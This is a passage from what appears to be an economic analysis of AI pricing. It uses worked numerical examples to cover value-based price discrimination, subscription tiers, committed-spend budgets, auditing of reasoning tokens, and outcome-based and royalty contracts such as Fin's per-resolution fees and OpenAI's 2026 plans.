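| What every task is worth | Each task at its full worth | $1,289 | $0 | $0 |

If a provider can recognise an emergency but nothing else about what a task is worth, it takes the $440 that the user with the broken machine used to keep, and there are still no buyers for memos.

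Users do better if the provider can recognise simple-looking tasks but can't tell the two short contract reviews among them from the memos. It charges $3 for each task in that group, because it earns $204 at that price and would earn only $118 at $60. It keeps the price of the remaining tasks at $60, because at $500 it would lose all eight of the other reviews. Every task gets done, and both the provider and its users are better off than if the provider had no information.

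In a larger market with the same mix of tasks, users could get the full $640. The grouping that achieves this combines all the memos with about 32% of the reviews and diagnoses. The provider earns the same from that group whether it charges $3 or $60. If it charges $3, its total earnings stay at $649 and users receive all the extra value.

The theorem shows that such groupings exist, but a provider has no reason to look for them. In the example, it would earn another $114 if it learned to recognise the two short reviews and charged $60 for them. Dubé and Misra tried 62 combinations of ZipRecruiter's registration data, and customers' total surplus was at most 87% of what it was under the best single price. However, customers did slightly better when the site used all of the data than when it used some of the smaller sets, so a law that limits the use of personal data for pricing could leave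 them worse off if it removes the wrong data.

### What users can do about it

The simplest countermeasure is to hide what the task is for, but hiding identities alone may not achieve much. When Alavi and Nozari removed every mention of the buyer's job, hobbies, possessions and finances from their transcripts, the slope only fell from 1.00 to 0.93. However, they made these edits after the conversations, and they didn't test an agent that deliberately shopped like a poorer person.

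Giving the agent less information works better. In the headphone experiment, agents with a number to keep secret revealed far less than agents with a description. Priyanshu and colleagues found that a numerical price limit nearly eliminated the gap between rich and poor users for most of the capable models. Hiding users' financial data had a similar effect, but hiding other data often didn't help. When the researchers hid employment details from Opus 4.8, its insurance gap grew from $284 to $317 a month.

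These defences suit shopping better than AI work. A user can buy headphones without explaining why, but a model can't review a contract without seeing it. Even if a lawyer removes the names and amounts from a merger agreement, it will still be recognisable as one. Giving a false purpose may also lead to worse work. A model told that a payment system is a hobby project may not check for the errors that matter most. The ZipRecruiter study makes a similar point, that companies that misreport their details may get less suitable candidates because the site used the same details to match them.

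Users could also split a task into pieces. If the factory sends ten small questions about sensor readings instead of one request to find the fault, each may look like a $3 job. But the provider can put the pieces back together if they come from one account, so the factory would need several accounts or several suppliers. It would also need someone, or a model on its own hardware, to divide up the problem and combine the answers. Sending 50,000 tokens of background material ten times instead of once adds only $3.60 at the standard rate for Claude Fable 5.2. But the background material reveals the task's purpose, and without it the answers may be useless. Splitting should work best for routine work that divides naturally, such as checking a thousand invoices, where the value of each piece is low anyway.

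A zero-retention contract, under which the provider agrees not to store prompts and answers, stops the provider from building up a history of the customer's work, but it may not prevent value-based pricing. The estimates in the headphone experiment needed only one conversation, and ZipRecruiter's personalised prices were for new customers with no history. A provider could read a request, set a price using a model built from other customers' data, and then delete the request. A buyer worried about value-based pricing should ask for a term that forbids the provider from using the content of requests to set prices, whether or not it stores them.

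*When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models a market in which software sets the prices and the buyer's own software can demand proof of how it set them. Suppose a provider promises to leave users 40% of the value of each task, and the factory's agent requires that share. The provider estimates that the diagnosis is worth $500 and asks for $300. The agent estimates that it is worth $400, so it won't pay more than $240, and there is no deal. The provider can prove that it followed its rule, but this doesn't help, because the two sides disagree about the value.

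Proof can even help the provider, because an agent that sees good evidence for the $500 estimate may accept the $300 price. Users would benefit more from proof that the pricing software never received the prompt or the customer's files. Xie's framework includes evidence about which kinds of data went into a price, but the paper is theoretical.

A buying agent also has to bargain well. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,000 simulated negotiations between five frontier models. The buyers that conceded quickly kept the smallest share of the gains and closed the fewest deals. If the factory rents its buying agent from the seller, the seller's systems will process the agent's instructions, including the highest price it may pay.

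Alavi and Nozari suggest hiding the individual buyer instead, for example by pooling many people's purchases or by having an intermediary rewrite each request in generic terms. They haven't tested either idea. Services that resell access to several models already pool some purchases this way, although they could start pricing by value themselves.

### Whether any provider does this today

No AI provider is publicly known to set prices by inferring what a task is worth. Large customers pay different prices, but the reported differences come from negotiation and volume. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises reporting by The Information that Anthropic ends a big customer's discount when the customer reaches the usage limit in its contract. The customer then has to negotiate a new agreement or pay more. A company that has used up its allowance has probably found the model valuable, so the higher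 price falls on customers who are willing to pay more. But Anthropic can do this by counting usage, without reading prompts. A well-designed menu of plans can likewise get customers to reveal how much they value the service through the plan they choose, so the provider doesn't have to infer it.

Providers could conceal value-based pricing through private contracts or token counts. A provider could keep its published rate per token the same but have the model use more tokens on requests that look valuable, so the bill would rise with the value of the task.

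An authority or a large buyer could test for value-based pricing by sending pairs of requests that need the same work but describe different stakes. For example, it could submit the same software bug from otherwise identical accounts, once as part of a hobby project and once as part of a payment system. It could then compare the rates, token counts and answers over many pairs. Higher token use on the payment system wouldn't by itself prove value-based pricing, because the higher stakes may justify more careful work. That explanation would be much less convincing if the extra tokens didn't lead to better answers.

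## Tiers, budgets and other tariffs that make users reveal their value

With menu pricing, a provider offers several plans and lets customers choose among them, so it must control what each plan includes but doesn't need access to their prompts.

### A market with two kinds of user

Suppose a monopolist sells monthly plans that differ in quality, meaning anything that makes a plan better, such as a larger allowance or a stronger model. Half of the users value each unit of quality at $10 and the other half at $6. Supplying a quality of *q* costs *q*²/2 dollars, so each further unit costs more than the last. The efficient plan has 10 units for a high-value user and 6 for a low-value user. These plans create a surplus of $50 per high-value user and $18 per low-value user, or $34 on average.

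If the provider could recognise the two kinds of user, it would charge $100 for the large plan of 10 units and $36 for the small plan of 6, and capture all of the users' gains. If it can't, high-value users will choose the small plan, because they gain $24 from getting quality worth $60 to them for $36, and gain nothing from the large plan. To persuade them to buy the large plan, the provider would have to cut its price to $76. Economists call this an incentive constraint, meaning that users must do at least as well with the plan meant for them as with any other.

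The provider can also remove units from the small plan. Each unit it removes lets it charge high-value users another $4, because switching down becomes less attractive to them. With equal numbers of each kind of user, the most profitable size for the small plan is 6 − (10 − 6) = 2 units. The table shows the amounts earned, kept and lost as averages per user.

| Menu | Small plan | Large plan | Provider earns | Users keep | Lost | Capture share |
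|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider recognises each user | 6 units for $36 | 10 units for $100 | $34 | $0 | $0 | 100% |
| Efficient plans, users choose | 6 units for $36 | 10 units for $76 | $22 | $12 | $0 | 65% |
| Most profitable menu, users choose | 2 units for $12 | 10 units for $92 | $26 | $4 | $4 | 76% |
| Large plan only | none | 10 units for $100 | $25 | $0 | $9 | 74% |

With the best menu, the provider takes 76% of the available surplus without knowing anything about individual users. Low-value users gain nothing from the small plan, and offering it earns the provider only $1 more than selling the large plan alone. But it lowers the price high-value users pay from $100 to $92, because they could otherwise switch to the small plan. If high-value users made up more than 60% of the market, the provider would earn more by dropping the small plan.

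### From many tasks to one number

Real users differ in both the number and the value of their tasks. A law firm may have a few very valuable tasks each month, while a student may have hundreds of trivial ones. Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025), in *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*, show that a monopolist can still summarize each user with a single number, provided tokens improve all tasks in the same way. They revised the paper in March 2026. The steps below come from the original version, *The Economics of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2025).

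Each user has so many tasks that the model treats them as a continuum. Accuracy on each task has some value *w* to the user. Tokens make an answer more accurate, but each extra token helps less than the one before. In the main case, a task that uses *x* input tokens and *y* output tokens gives the user

*w* × *x*^α × *y*^β

where α and β are positive and add up to less than one. A further term covers fine-tuning, which means training the model a little more on data suited to the customer's work. Processing each kind of token costs the provider a constant amount.

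A user with a fixed number of tokens spends more of them on the valuable tasks. The total benefit then depends only on how many tokens the user has and on an index:

θ = (average of *w*^(1/(1−α−β)))^(1−α−β)

If α and β are both a quarter, the index θ is the square root of the average squared value. Suppose a quarter of one user's tasks are worth 10 each and the rest are worth nothing. That user's θ is √(0.25 × 100) = 5, the same as for a user whose tasks are all worth 5. These two users will choose the same plan and get the same total benefit from it, so the provider doesn't need to tell them apart.

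The problem is now the same as in the two-type market, but with many values instead of two. The provider gives the highest-value users the efficient amount, gives those in the middle less than the efficient amount, and excludes the lowest-value users.

In the 2026 revision, the best way to put this into effect is a different contract, a committed spend. The user pays upfront for a budget, then divides it between different kinds of token, each priced at marginal cost, which is what one more token costs the provider. In the two-type market, a high-value user would pay $92 for a $50 balance, and a low-value user would pay $12 for a $2 balance. The provider's profit comes from the upfront payment. Because every kind of token is priced at marginal cost, users choose the mix that gives them the most value for the computing it uses.

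The 2025 version reached its result with two-part tariffs, which combine an upfront fee with marked-up tokens. In its worked example, the token markup falls as use rises, although its abstract mentions higher markups for more intensive users. The heaviest users pay cost for each token plus a large fee, while a user with half their index pays twice the cost per token plus a much smaller fee. The revision also adds competition from open-source models. TSE explains that a provider should respond to this competition by cutting its mid-range prices.

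The same worked example gives a more cautious estimate of what menus can capture. Task values and the number of tasks both vary evenly between zero and a maximum, and the provider makes a profit of 0.090 per user. On the same assumptions, the available surplus is 0.202, so the provider captures 44%. Users keep 30%, and 26% is lost because the provider restricts the smaller plans. In the two-type market, the provider only had to deter users from switching from the large plan to the small one. With a whole range of users, anyone can move to a slightly smaller plan, so the provider must leave some surplus to everyone above the bottom of the range.

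If the provider could also dictate how many tokens went to each task, its share would rise only from 44% to 50%. So a monopolist could get most of the profit it would make with that control just by selling budgets of the right sizes.

The model works less well when valuable tasks don't need more computing. In the market of 111 tasks, the memo and the fault diagnosis cost the same to serve, and the factory won't buy a bigger budget when it needs only one answer. To separate the factory from the others, the provider must vary something else that the factory cares about, such as speed.

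Suppose an answer tomorrow is worth only $200 to the factory, because the line stands idle for another day, while the other users don't mind waiting. The provider sells slow answers for $60 and fast ones for $360. The factory would gain $140 from either, so $360 is the most it would pay for a fast answer. The provider earns $949, or 74% of the surplus, compared with $649 at a single price. If it charged $120 for fast answers, just double the slow price, it would earn $709, or 55%.

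### The menus on sale

*From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (Gupta, 2026) surveyed public price pages in September 2026. Of the AI companies' products it covered, 29 had public prices, and 16 of those were subscriptions with a usage limit, by far the most common type. Another 23 had no public prices, so the proportion across the whole market may be different.

Claude's individual plans fit the theory in some ways. The table combines the monthly prices given earlier with Anthropic's comparison of what the plans include.

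| Plan | Price | Weekly use | Fable models | Priority at busy times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $20 | 1× | Extra charge | No |
| Max | $100 | 5× | Up to half of the weekly limit | Yes |
| Ultra | $200 | 10× | Up to half of the weekly limit | Yes |

In theory, heavy users should pay less per unit. Anthropic charges $20 per unit of weekly allowance on every plan, but the larger plans include better terms. Pro subscribers have to buy pay-as-you-go credits to use Fable, on top of their $20 subscription, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*. Max and Ultra also include monthly developer credits of $100 and $200 respectively, equal to the price of each plan.

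Reserving a model for the expensive plans is a form of versioning, which means selling different versions of a product to separate buyers by how much they value it. As recently as March 2026, TSE said that all of Claude's paid plans gave access to the same family of models, with stronger models using up the allowance faster. That design already limited how much a Pro subscriber could cost Anthropic. Keeping Fable out of the Pro allowance therefore looks more like an attempt to move high-value users up to Max than a way to recover costs, although a shortage of chips could also explain it.

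OpenAI has similar tiers. *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists plans at $100, $200 and $500 a month, and only the $500 plan includes Ultrafast. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Pro, it offered the model on its Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, while the cheaper Plus plan got the underlying model only in ChatGPT Work and Codex, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*.

Developers can choose from an even longer menu of speeds. These are OpenAI's prices for a million output tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra:

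| Service | Price |
|---|---|
| Batch | $20 |
| Background, within 8 hours | $24 |
| Background, within 2 hours | $28 |
| Standard | $40 |
| Fast | $80 |
| Ultrafast, through February 2027 | $120 |
| Ultrafast, from March 2027 | $240 |

From March, the most urgent customers will pay twelve times as much as the most patient for the same number of tokens. Some of the difference must reflect cost, since patient customers can use chips that would otherwise be idle, and very fast answers use hardware that could otherwise serve several users at once. Anthropic charges double for up to 2.5 times the speed. To find out how much of these premiums is versioning rather than cost, an authority would need to know how many tokens per hour the same chips produce at each speed.

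Menus also let a provider raise the effective price without changing the advertised one. When OpenAI reopened its $200 plan, it gave new subscribers a smaller allowance than existing subscribers whose terms it protected. Many other products come with monthly credits that the seller can revalue. If a video goes from 10 credits to 15, a 300-credit plan covers 20 videos instead of 30 for the same fee. Gupta points out that the seller can also keep the savings when its computing costs fall, because the allowance doesn't adjust automatically. Analysts therefore need to track what a subscription buys as well as its price.

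Linear token prices for developers are harder to fit into the theory. TSE argues that they are meant to maximise total value, but in that case they would equal marginal cost. The 85% margin reported for Anthropic suggests that its token prices are well above that. TSE also cites a fall of around 90% in the cost of GPT-4-level capability over 16 months, but competition could also have caused that. Large customers can instead negotiate committed-spend contracts, which the 2026 version of the theory recommends.

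### Why charging by the seat captures less

Charging per employee works well for software that people use in their existing jobs, because firms with more users usually get more value. It works badly for AI that replaces staff. UC Davis' *When More Means Less* reports a 2025 talk in which Hemant Bhargava, a professor of management there, called it a paradox that firms cutting the most jobs gain the most from the AI but pay the least for it.

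Suppose two firms each employ 100 support agents at $4,000 a month and buy AI at $25 a seat. One keeps all its staff, answers customers a bit faster, and pays $2,500. The other cuts its team to 40, saves $240,000 a month in wages, and pays $1,000. If the provider improves the model so that 20 agents are enough, the second firm's savings rise to $320,000 a month, but the provider's revenue from it halves to $500.

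The provider could raise the seat price, but the firm that kept its staff might cancel. Bhargava argues that negotiated discounts could make the problem worse, because the firms that use AI best may also get the deepest discounts.

Sellers have mostly responded by adding usage charges to the seat price. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, charges for premium requests beyond each user's allowance. Notion, which makes software for documents and projects, started with a flat AI add-on and introduced credits for its AI agents in May 2026. The second firm's bill could then rise even as its headcount falls, because the AI is doing more of the work, but the bill would still depend on how much work the AI does rather than on the wages saved.

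### How the bill can vary at a fixed token price

At a fixed price per token, the bill still depends on how many tokens the model uses, many of which it generates while reasoning, before it answers. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's and Google's documentation showing that both charge for this reasoning as well as the output. Users typically see only a summary of the reasoning.

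If users choose the amount of reasoning themselves, the bill rises only slowly with the value of the task. Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu (2026), in *Keep, Customize, or Exit*, assume that reasoning raises the chance of a correct answer by up to *A*, and that the gain levels off at a rate *b*. Leaving aside the cost of waiting, a user who values a correct answer at *v* and pays *p* per token will choose

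reasoning tokens = (1 ÷ *b*) × ln(*v* × *A* × *b* ÷ *p*)

The table applies this to the three tasks at Astra's output price of 4 cents per thousand tokens. It assumes that reasoning can add 30 percentage points of accuracy and that *b* is 0.5 per thousand tokens.

| Task | Value | Reasoning tokens | Cost of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo | $3 | 4,800 | $0.19 |
| Contract review | $60 | 10,800 | $0.43 |
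| Fault diagnosis | $500 | 15,100 | $0.60 |

The diagnosis is worth 167 times as much as the memo but costs only about three times as much, because further reasoning soon stops helping.

Most people won't calculate any of this and will use the default setting. Gundogan and colleagues prove that the default changes how much reasoning takes place only if users value the convenience of not having to change it. Suppose that convenience is worth 10 cents to the person writing the memo. The provider could then set the default as high as about 9,100 tokens, and the user would accept it and pay 36 cents instead of 19. The extra reasoning would make the memo worth only about 7 cents more to the user.

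The researchers tested their accuracy formula on two small open-weight models, not on people, so they didn't measure how much users care about convenience. Large customers who run the same task thousands of times have good reason to adjust the setting, but someone asking a single question probably doesn't. A high default may give better answers, so it isn't by itself evidence of overcharging. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5, for example, has five reasoning levels and defaults to the middle one, "high".

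A seller could go further and price each request separately. *Prediction-Assisted Pricing and Admission for LLM APIs with Stochastic Token Consumption* (Wong, 2026) describes an algorithm that does this. It sorts requests into segments using information such as the type of task, the kind of organisation and how urgent the request seems. It then picks a model, a token limit and a price, or makes no offer if the computing capacity would earn more elsewhere. It starts with predictions about each segment and corrects them as customers accept or refuse offers.

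In a simulation where the predictions could be quite wrong, the algorithm earned 94.8% of the revenue available to a seller that already knew how each segment behaved on average. It earned 90.8% without corrections and 82.5% without predictions. These percentages don't measure how much of users' value the seller captures, because the benchmark seller also knows only segment averages. If the segments matched the three tasks in the market of 111, the algorithm would learn to charge close to $3, $60 and $500, but if it put all three into one segment, it would learn to charge the single price of $60.

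Wong tested the algorithm only on synthetic data and left out repeat customers, who could refuse a few high offers so that the algorithm would charge them less later.

### Whether users can check the token count

Customers have to trust the provider when their bill depends on a number that only the provider can see. Even visible text can be divided into different numbers of tokens. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that generates "Damascus" as two tokens, which the provider could report as four. The user would then pay twice as much for the same word and couldn't prove that anything was wrong.

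Artola Velasco and colleagues show that charging by the character would remove the incentive to do this, and that a provider could switch while keeping the same average margin. This pricing would help much less with hidden reasoning, since users can't count characters they never see.

Outside auditors can't yet reliably detect overbilling. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, examined three existing auditing methods and found that a dishonest provider could get around all of them, because the auditor depends on evidence that the provider controls. The paper doesn't show that any major provider overbills, and a provider caught inflating its token counts could lose large customers.

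A more promising approach is to produce evidence while the model runs. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, built a prototype in which the user signs an authorisation, each company that handles the request signs a record, and an auditor matches every call to one receipt. This catches a reseller that bills one call twice and leaves out another, even if each receipt is genuine. Protected hardware or a cryptographic proof can confirm that the token count belongs to that run. With signed receipts, the system ran at 94% to 107% of normal speed across five models and added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request. Performance is therefore not much of an obstacle to basic receipts, but providers would have to agree to issue them.

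An accurate count still doesn't show that the tokens were necessary. If a provider made its model reason longer on requests that look valuable, every receipt would still be correct. *Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026) connects this to the economics of credence goods, such as car repairs, which customers can't easily evaluate even after buying them. A large buyer can partly protect itself by fixing the reasoning level and a token limit in advance, then running a sample of its tasks at the next level down. If the cheaper answers are just as good, the buyer has been paying for reasoning it didn't need.

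## Charging for results or for a share of the proceeds

Customers owe subscription fees and token charges whether or not the AI's answers are good. Two other types of contract tie payment to what the AI achieves. Outcome-based pricing usually charges a fixed fee per result, while a royalty or profit-sharing deal charges a percentage of what the customer later earns or saves. On the August earnings call, Marc Benioff, chief executive of the customer-management software company Salesforce (2026), described the first as a dollar for each completed phone call and the second as $2 "because we made you 20".

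Sellers often call both "outcome-based", but they work very differently. In the market of 111 tasks, suppose the AI always succeeds. A fixed fee per completed task is then the same as a single price, and the provider again does best at $60. Charging only when the AI works doesn't separate the memo from the fault diagnosis. Charging a percentage does:

| Contract | Provider earns | Users keep | Lost | Capture share |
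|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 per completed task | $649 | $440 | $200 | 50% |
| 10% of each task's value | $99 | $990 | $200 | 8% |
| 40% of each task's value | $449 | $840 | $0 | 35% |
| 60% of each task's value | $729 | $560 | $0 | 57% |

A price based on value can still be low. At 10%, the rate in Benioff's example, the provider earns less than a sixth of what it would from the flat fee. It also declines to serve the memos, because 30 cents doesn't cover their $1 cost. The provider earns more than it would from the flat fee only if its percentage exceeds about 54%.

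### What counts as a result

Fin, a customer-service agent, has the best-documented fixed fees. Its maker, formerly Intercom, renamed itself after the product, and Salesforce completed its purchase of the company in September. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, the company charges 99 cents when the agent resolves a conversation, completes a procedure that the customer has set up to end with a handoff, or rules out a sales prospect, and $9.99 when it finds that a prospect qualifies. It charges only once per conversation.

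The $9.99 charge for a qualified lead is the closest thing to value-based pricing on any public price list in this market. Fin probably does about as much work to qualify a prospect as to rule one out, but the qualified lead costs ten times as much. Within each category, though, the price is flat, so a lead that turns into a $500 sale costs the same as one that turns into a $5 million contract.

A resolution is hard to define. If the person does not reply within 24 hours of Fin's last answer, Fin counts the problem as solved and charges for it. There is no charge if Fin's last message was a clarifying question. Fin also cancels the charge if the person returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. But the problem still counts as solved if the person gives up and phones instead, or takes their business elsewhere.

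The seller's own software determines which conversations count as resolved, as My AskAI's *Intercom Fin AI Pricing Explained* points out. My AskAI sells a rival product, but the problem is real. A buyer can check the count by contacting a random sample of the people who stopped replying. If a quarter of the billed conversations ended because the person gave up, the buyer is paying $1.32 for each real resolution rather than 99 cents.

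Definitions of a billable result also vary between sellers and over time. Sierra, another customer-service company, gets paid only if no human steps in, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *OpenAI新付费方式* (2026). Intercom originally billed for Fin only when it resolved a conversation, but later widened the unit to "outcomes", which include some handoffs to a human, arguing that a well-prepared handoff is valuable too. That may be true, but the wider definition lets Intercom bill for more conversations without changing the 99-cent price.

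The AI provider and its customer have much less to argue about when an outsider decides the result. For example, when a shop contests a disputed card payment, the card network decides who gets the money, and the shop can see the result in its account.

### Who pays when the AI fails

With a fixed fee per result, the seller pays for the computing used in failed attempts. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, each success costs *c* ÷ *p* on average. 机器之心 cites a survey of 8,128 users that found AI agents completed about three-quarters of the work people gave them. At that rate, a coding task that uses $6.72 of tokens per attempt costs the seller $8.96 per success, so a lower fee loses money.

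Fin's maker accepted such losses at first. *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that the company charged 99 cents per resolution and expected each one to cost it $1.21. The company later reached what its chief executive calls software-level margins.

The customer still bears much of the risk. If Fin gives a wrong answer about a refund, cancelling the charge saves the buyer 99 cents but doesn't win back the person Fin misled. On one plan, Intercom lists a $49 monthly subscription that includes 50 resolutions, so the buyer pays $49 even in a month when Fin resolves nothing. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, takes on more of this risk than most providers. According to 机器之心, it promises business customers up to $10 million if the finished work is worth less than they paid, but it pays in credits for its own product.

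### What a 99-cent resolution is worth

Sacra's *Per-Resolution Pricing Aligns Incentives* puts the cost of a support request handled by a person at $10 to $15. Suppose a company sends 100 conversations to Fin, which resolves 76 of them, the average rate Salesforce gave when it announced the purchase. At $0.99 per resolution, the company pays $75.24. If each conversation costs the provider 20 cents to run, including the 24 that fail, the provider earns about $55, a margin of 73%, which would fit the description "software-level".

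| Assumption | Value of the resolutions | Provider earns | Capture share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human contact costs $15 | $1,140 | $55 | 5% |
| A human contact costs $10 | $760 | $55 | 7% |
| $10, but a quarter of those billed had given up | $570 | $55 | 10% |
| The AI handles easy cases that would have cost $4 | $304 | $55 | 19% |
| $10, with a fee of $1.50 instead of 99 cents | $760 | $94 | 13% |

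The fourth row may be the most realistic. The $10 to $15 is an average over all requests, and an AI agent mostly resolves the quick ones, so it saves less than that per request. The saving is smaller still if the company keeps the same number of support staff. Even in that row, the buyer keeps about four-fifths of the gain, and it keeps more in the others.

The shares in the table go to everyone involved in supplying the AI, not just the company that built the model. A support company that rents its model from OpenAI or Anthropic pays them part of its fee in token charges. Fin now runs on its own models, so the frontier providers may earn nothing from those conversations.

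### Taking a share of what the customer earns

A percentage deal requires everything a fixed fee does, plus a measure of how much the customer gained. Measuring the gain requires a baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without the AI. 机器之心 gives the example of a company whose sales rise 20% in the three months after it adopts an AI agent. Some of the increase may come from a new product, an advertising campaign or the season.

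Salesforce is negotiating with a large American digital platform, a $40 million customer, over either a deal based on outcomes or an unlimited-use agreement. The platform uses Salesforce's agent to contact merchants who have signed up but aren't selling anything, and the agent handles about 1,500 interactions a day.

The cleanest baseline would come from leaving a random group of merchants alone. Suppose the agent contacts 8,000 of 10,000 dormant merchants, and 480 of them (6%) start selling again. Of the 2,000 it leaves alone, 80 (4%) do so anyway. At that rate, about 320 of the 480 would have come back without any contact, and the agent is responsible for only about 160. Under a contract that charged for every returning merchant, the customer would pay for three times as many as the AI brought back. But a holdout group costs both sides money while it lasts, and a one-off project may have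 no comparable group to leave alone.

The contract also has to specify what the percentage applies to. In Benioff's example, Salesforce takes $2 because it raised the customer's *revenue* by $20. If the customer makes 50 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, its gain is $10 and Salesforce gets a fifth of it. A retailer that makes 10 cents on the dollar gains only $2, and Salesforce takes all of it. App-store commissions are also percentages of revenue. A low-margin business would do better to share profit or savings instead, although it would then have to show the seller its costs.

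Even a perfect baseline doesn't determine how to divide the credit. Suppose a drug company uses a model to find a promising molecule, then spends years testing it. The drug wouldn't exist without both the model and the tests, so either side could claim that the whole gain depended on it. They would have to bargain over the split, and the result would depend on their alternatives. If a rival model would have suggested the same molecule for $50 of tokens, the drug company has little reason to give up a percentage of its sales.

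Royalties suit drugs better than most products because drug companies record their sales product by product and are used to paying royalties on patents. By contrast, a bank that uses ChatGPT in every department couldn't say how much of its profit came from ChatGPT.

The wait is a bigger problem. Suppose a provider waives $10 million in fees on each project for a royalty, one project in ten succeeds, and the money arrives after ten years. To earn a 10% annual return, the provider needs about $260 million from each success, which at a 2% royalty takes $13 billion of sales. A large drug company that believed in its project would rather pay the $10 million. The companies most eager for the royalty would be those short of cash and those with the least faith in their own projects.

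Experience so far is discouraging. Older AI drug-discovery firms such as Recursion signed deals that would pay them large sums for successful drugs, but few if any successes have followed, according to a passage from The Information quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI to Take a Percentage from Customer AI-Assisted R&D Outcomes*. The podcast Latent Space observes that companies that start by selling AI to drug makers usually end up developing their own drugs. This avoids disputes over credit and lets the AI company keep whatever the drug earns, but the company has to pay for the trials.

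### OpenAI's plans in 2026

OpenAI has discussed both charging for results and taking a share of the proceeds, but it seems to have gone further with charging for results. On 18 January its finance chief, Friar (2026), predicted in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that licensing, intellectual-property agreements and outcome-based pricing would "share in the value created". In a podcast interview quoted in *OpenAI's finance chief just dropped some hints*, she suggested that OpenAI could take part of a drug's sales if its technology led to the drug's discovery. At Davos she spoke of a licence to the drug itself, and The Information reported her remarks as a plan to take a cut of customers' discoveries.

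Many people understood this as a claim on anything they might invent with ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries* reports that Kevin Weil of OpenAI said the company wasn't doing this, and that any future deal would be a bespoke agreement with a large organisation and wouldn't affect individual users. A claim on individuals would have been nearly impossible to enforce anyway, since users could hide what they had asked or switch to a rival.

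In February, chief executive Sam Altman described a narrower version, in which OpenAI might cover a drug company's AI costs in exchange for a royalty. He said OpenAI had no such partnerships (Bloomberg, *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery*, 2026). The next day, Albergotti (2026) dismissed the idea in *Why OpenAI's drug royalties proposal won't work*. No royalty deal between OpenAI and a customer is publicly known.

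Over the summer, OpenAI turned its attention to charging for completed work. In July its chair, Bret Taylor, predicted that corporate technology teams would focus more on outcome-based pricing within 12 months (Chang, 2026, *OpenAI chair says enterprise AI will shift from token costs to outcomes*). Taylor also co-founded Sierra, which already charges for outcomes. At the end of August, The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reported that some major customers could pay only when the AI completed tasks such as support conversations. According to 机器之心, the report relies on one unnamed source, and OpenAI declined to comment.

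Friar partly confirmed it about a week later. Hu reports in *OpenAI offers AI for chip design, touts cost advantage over open-source* that she told investors OpenAI was experimenting with prices based on business outcomes. At the same event, she said that OpenAI had cut the price of its cheaper Luna model by 80% and that usage had risen about tenfold. In *The Work Now Within Reach* (2026), published the same week, Friar writes that customers care about the completed task, but that revenue still comes from advertising, subscriptions and usage.

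### Whether this takes more from users

Charging for results might capture more of users' gains, partly because buyers are often unsure whether the AI works. Suppose resolving a customer's query is worth $10 to the buyer, and the seller knows that its agent succeeds 76% of the time, but the buyer expects 40%. The buyer will pay at most $4 per attempt, but it will pay up to $10 per success regardless of the success rate it expects. At $10 per success, the seller would earn an average of $7.60 per attempt. This advantage shrinks once the buyer has a few months of its own results and can compare the fee with the cost of the tokens.

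A second reason is that the seller keeps any savings on computing. Under token pricing, customers can cut their bills by sending routine work to cheaper models, and Axios' *OpenAI's CFO pitches a new way to measure AI's value* reports that many now do so. When customers pay per result, the seller chooses the model and keeps the savings. Fin's price has stayed at 99 cents since 2023, according to My AskAI, while its cost per resolution has fallen from an expected $1.21 to well below the price. On the assumptions above, with a human contact costing $10, Fin's capture share has risen from slightly below zero to 7%. Buyers have also gained if the resolution rate has risen. An increase from 64% to 76% would save them $120 per 100 conversations and bring the seller about $12.

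Competition pushes prices down, because buyers can easily compare a price per resolution with the cost of a human agent and with other sellers' prices. Fin charges 99 cents. My AskAI's *What is Outcome-Based Pricing?* (2026) puts Zendesk's price at $1.50, and Sacra's *Decagon per-resolution outcome pricing* puts Sierra's at about $1.50. If sellers could charge what a resolution is worth, these prices would be much closer to $10. They are nearer to the cost of providing one, which suggests that competition limits the price more than the value to the customer does.

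Both sides can also game the contract. A seller that gets paid when customers stop replying has a reason to make the button for a human agent hard to find. A buyer can avoid the charge by having an employee take over at the last step, after the AI has done nearly all the work. Under a profit-sharing deal, the buyer can credit its gains to something else. Wilkinson (2026), in *Salesforce’s Outcome-Based Pricing*, advises buyers to settle baselines, attribution, exclusions and quality thresholds before they sign. That takes lawyers and analysts, so it makes sense only for large contracts.

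Large customers are also the ones most able to leave. A company with a million support conversations a year would pay Fin about $752,000. If it could run its own agent for 20 cents a conversation, it would save $552,000 a year before paying the engineers, which may well be enough to justify building one. A company with 10,000 conversations would save only about $5,500, which isn't enough. David Friedberg, who runs the plant-breeding company Ohalo, said on the Salesforce call that Ohalo now builds all of its own industry-specific software. But he bought Salesforce's general customer database after trying to build one over a weekend and finding out how much maintenance and security it needed.

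Charging for results is still uncommon, but it is spreading. Rike and Buchanan cite a survey in which 23% of companies building AI products charged this way, up from 18% six months earlier. Even at Fin, it may not be the main source of income. Rallies' *Salesforce to Pay $3.6 Billion for Fin’s AI Agent Achieving 76% Resolution* reports two million queries a week and annual recurring revenue of $400 million. If Fin resolves 76% of those queries at 99 cents each, they would bring in about $78 million a year, or about a fifth of the total. The rest presumably comes mostly from seats and other subscriptions.

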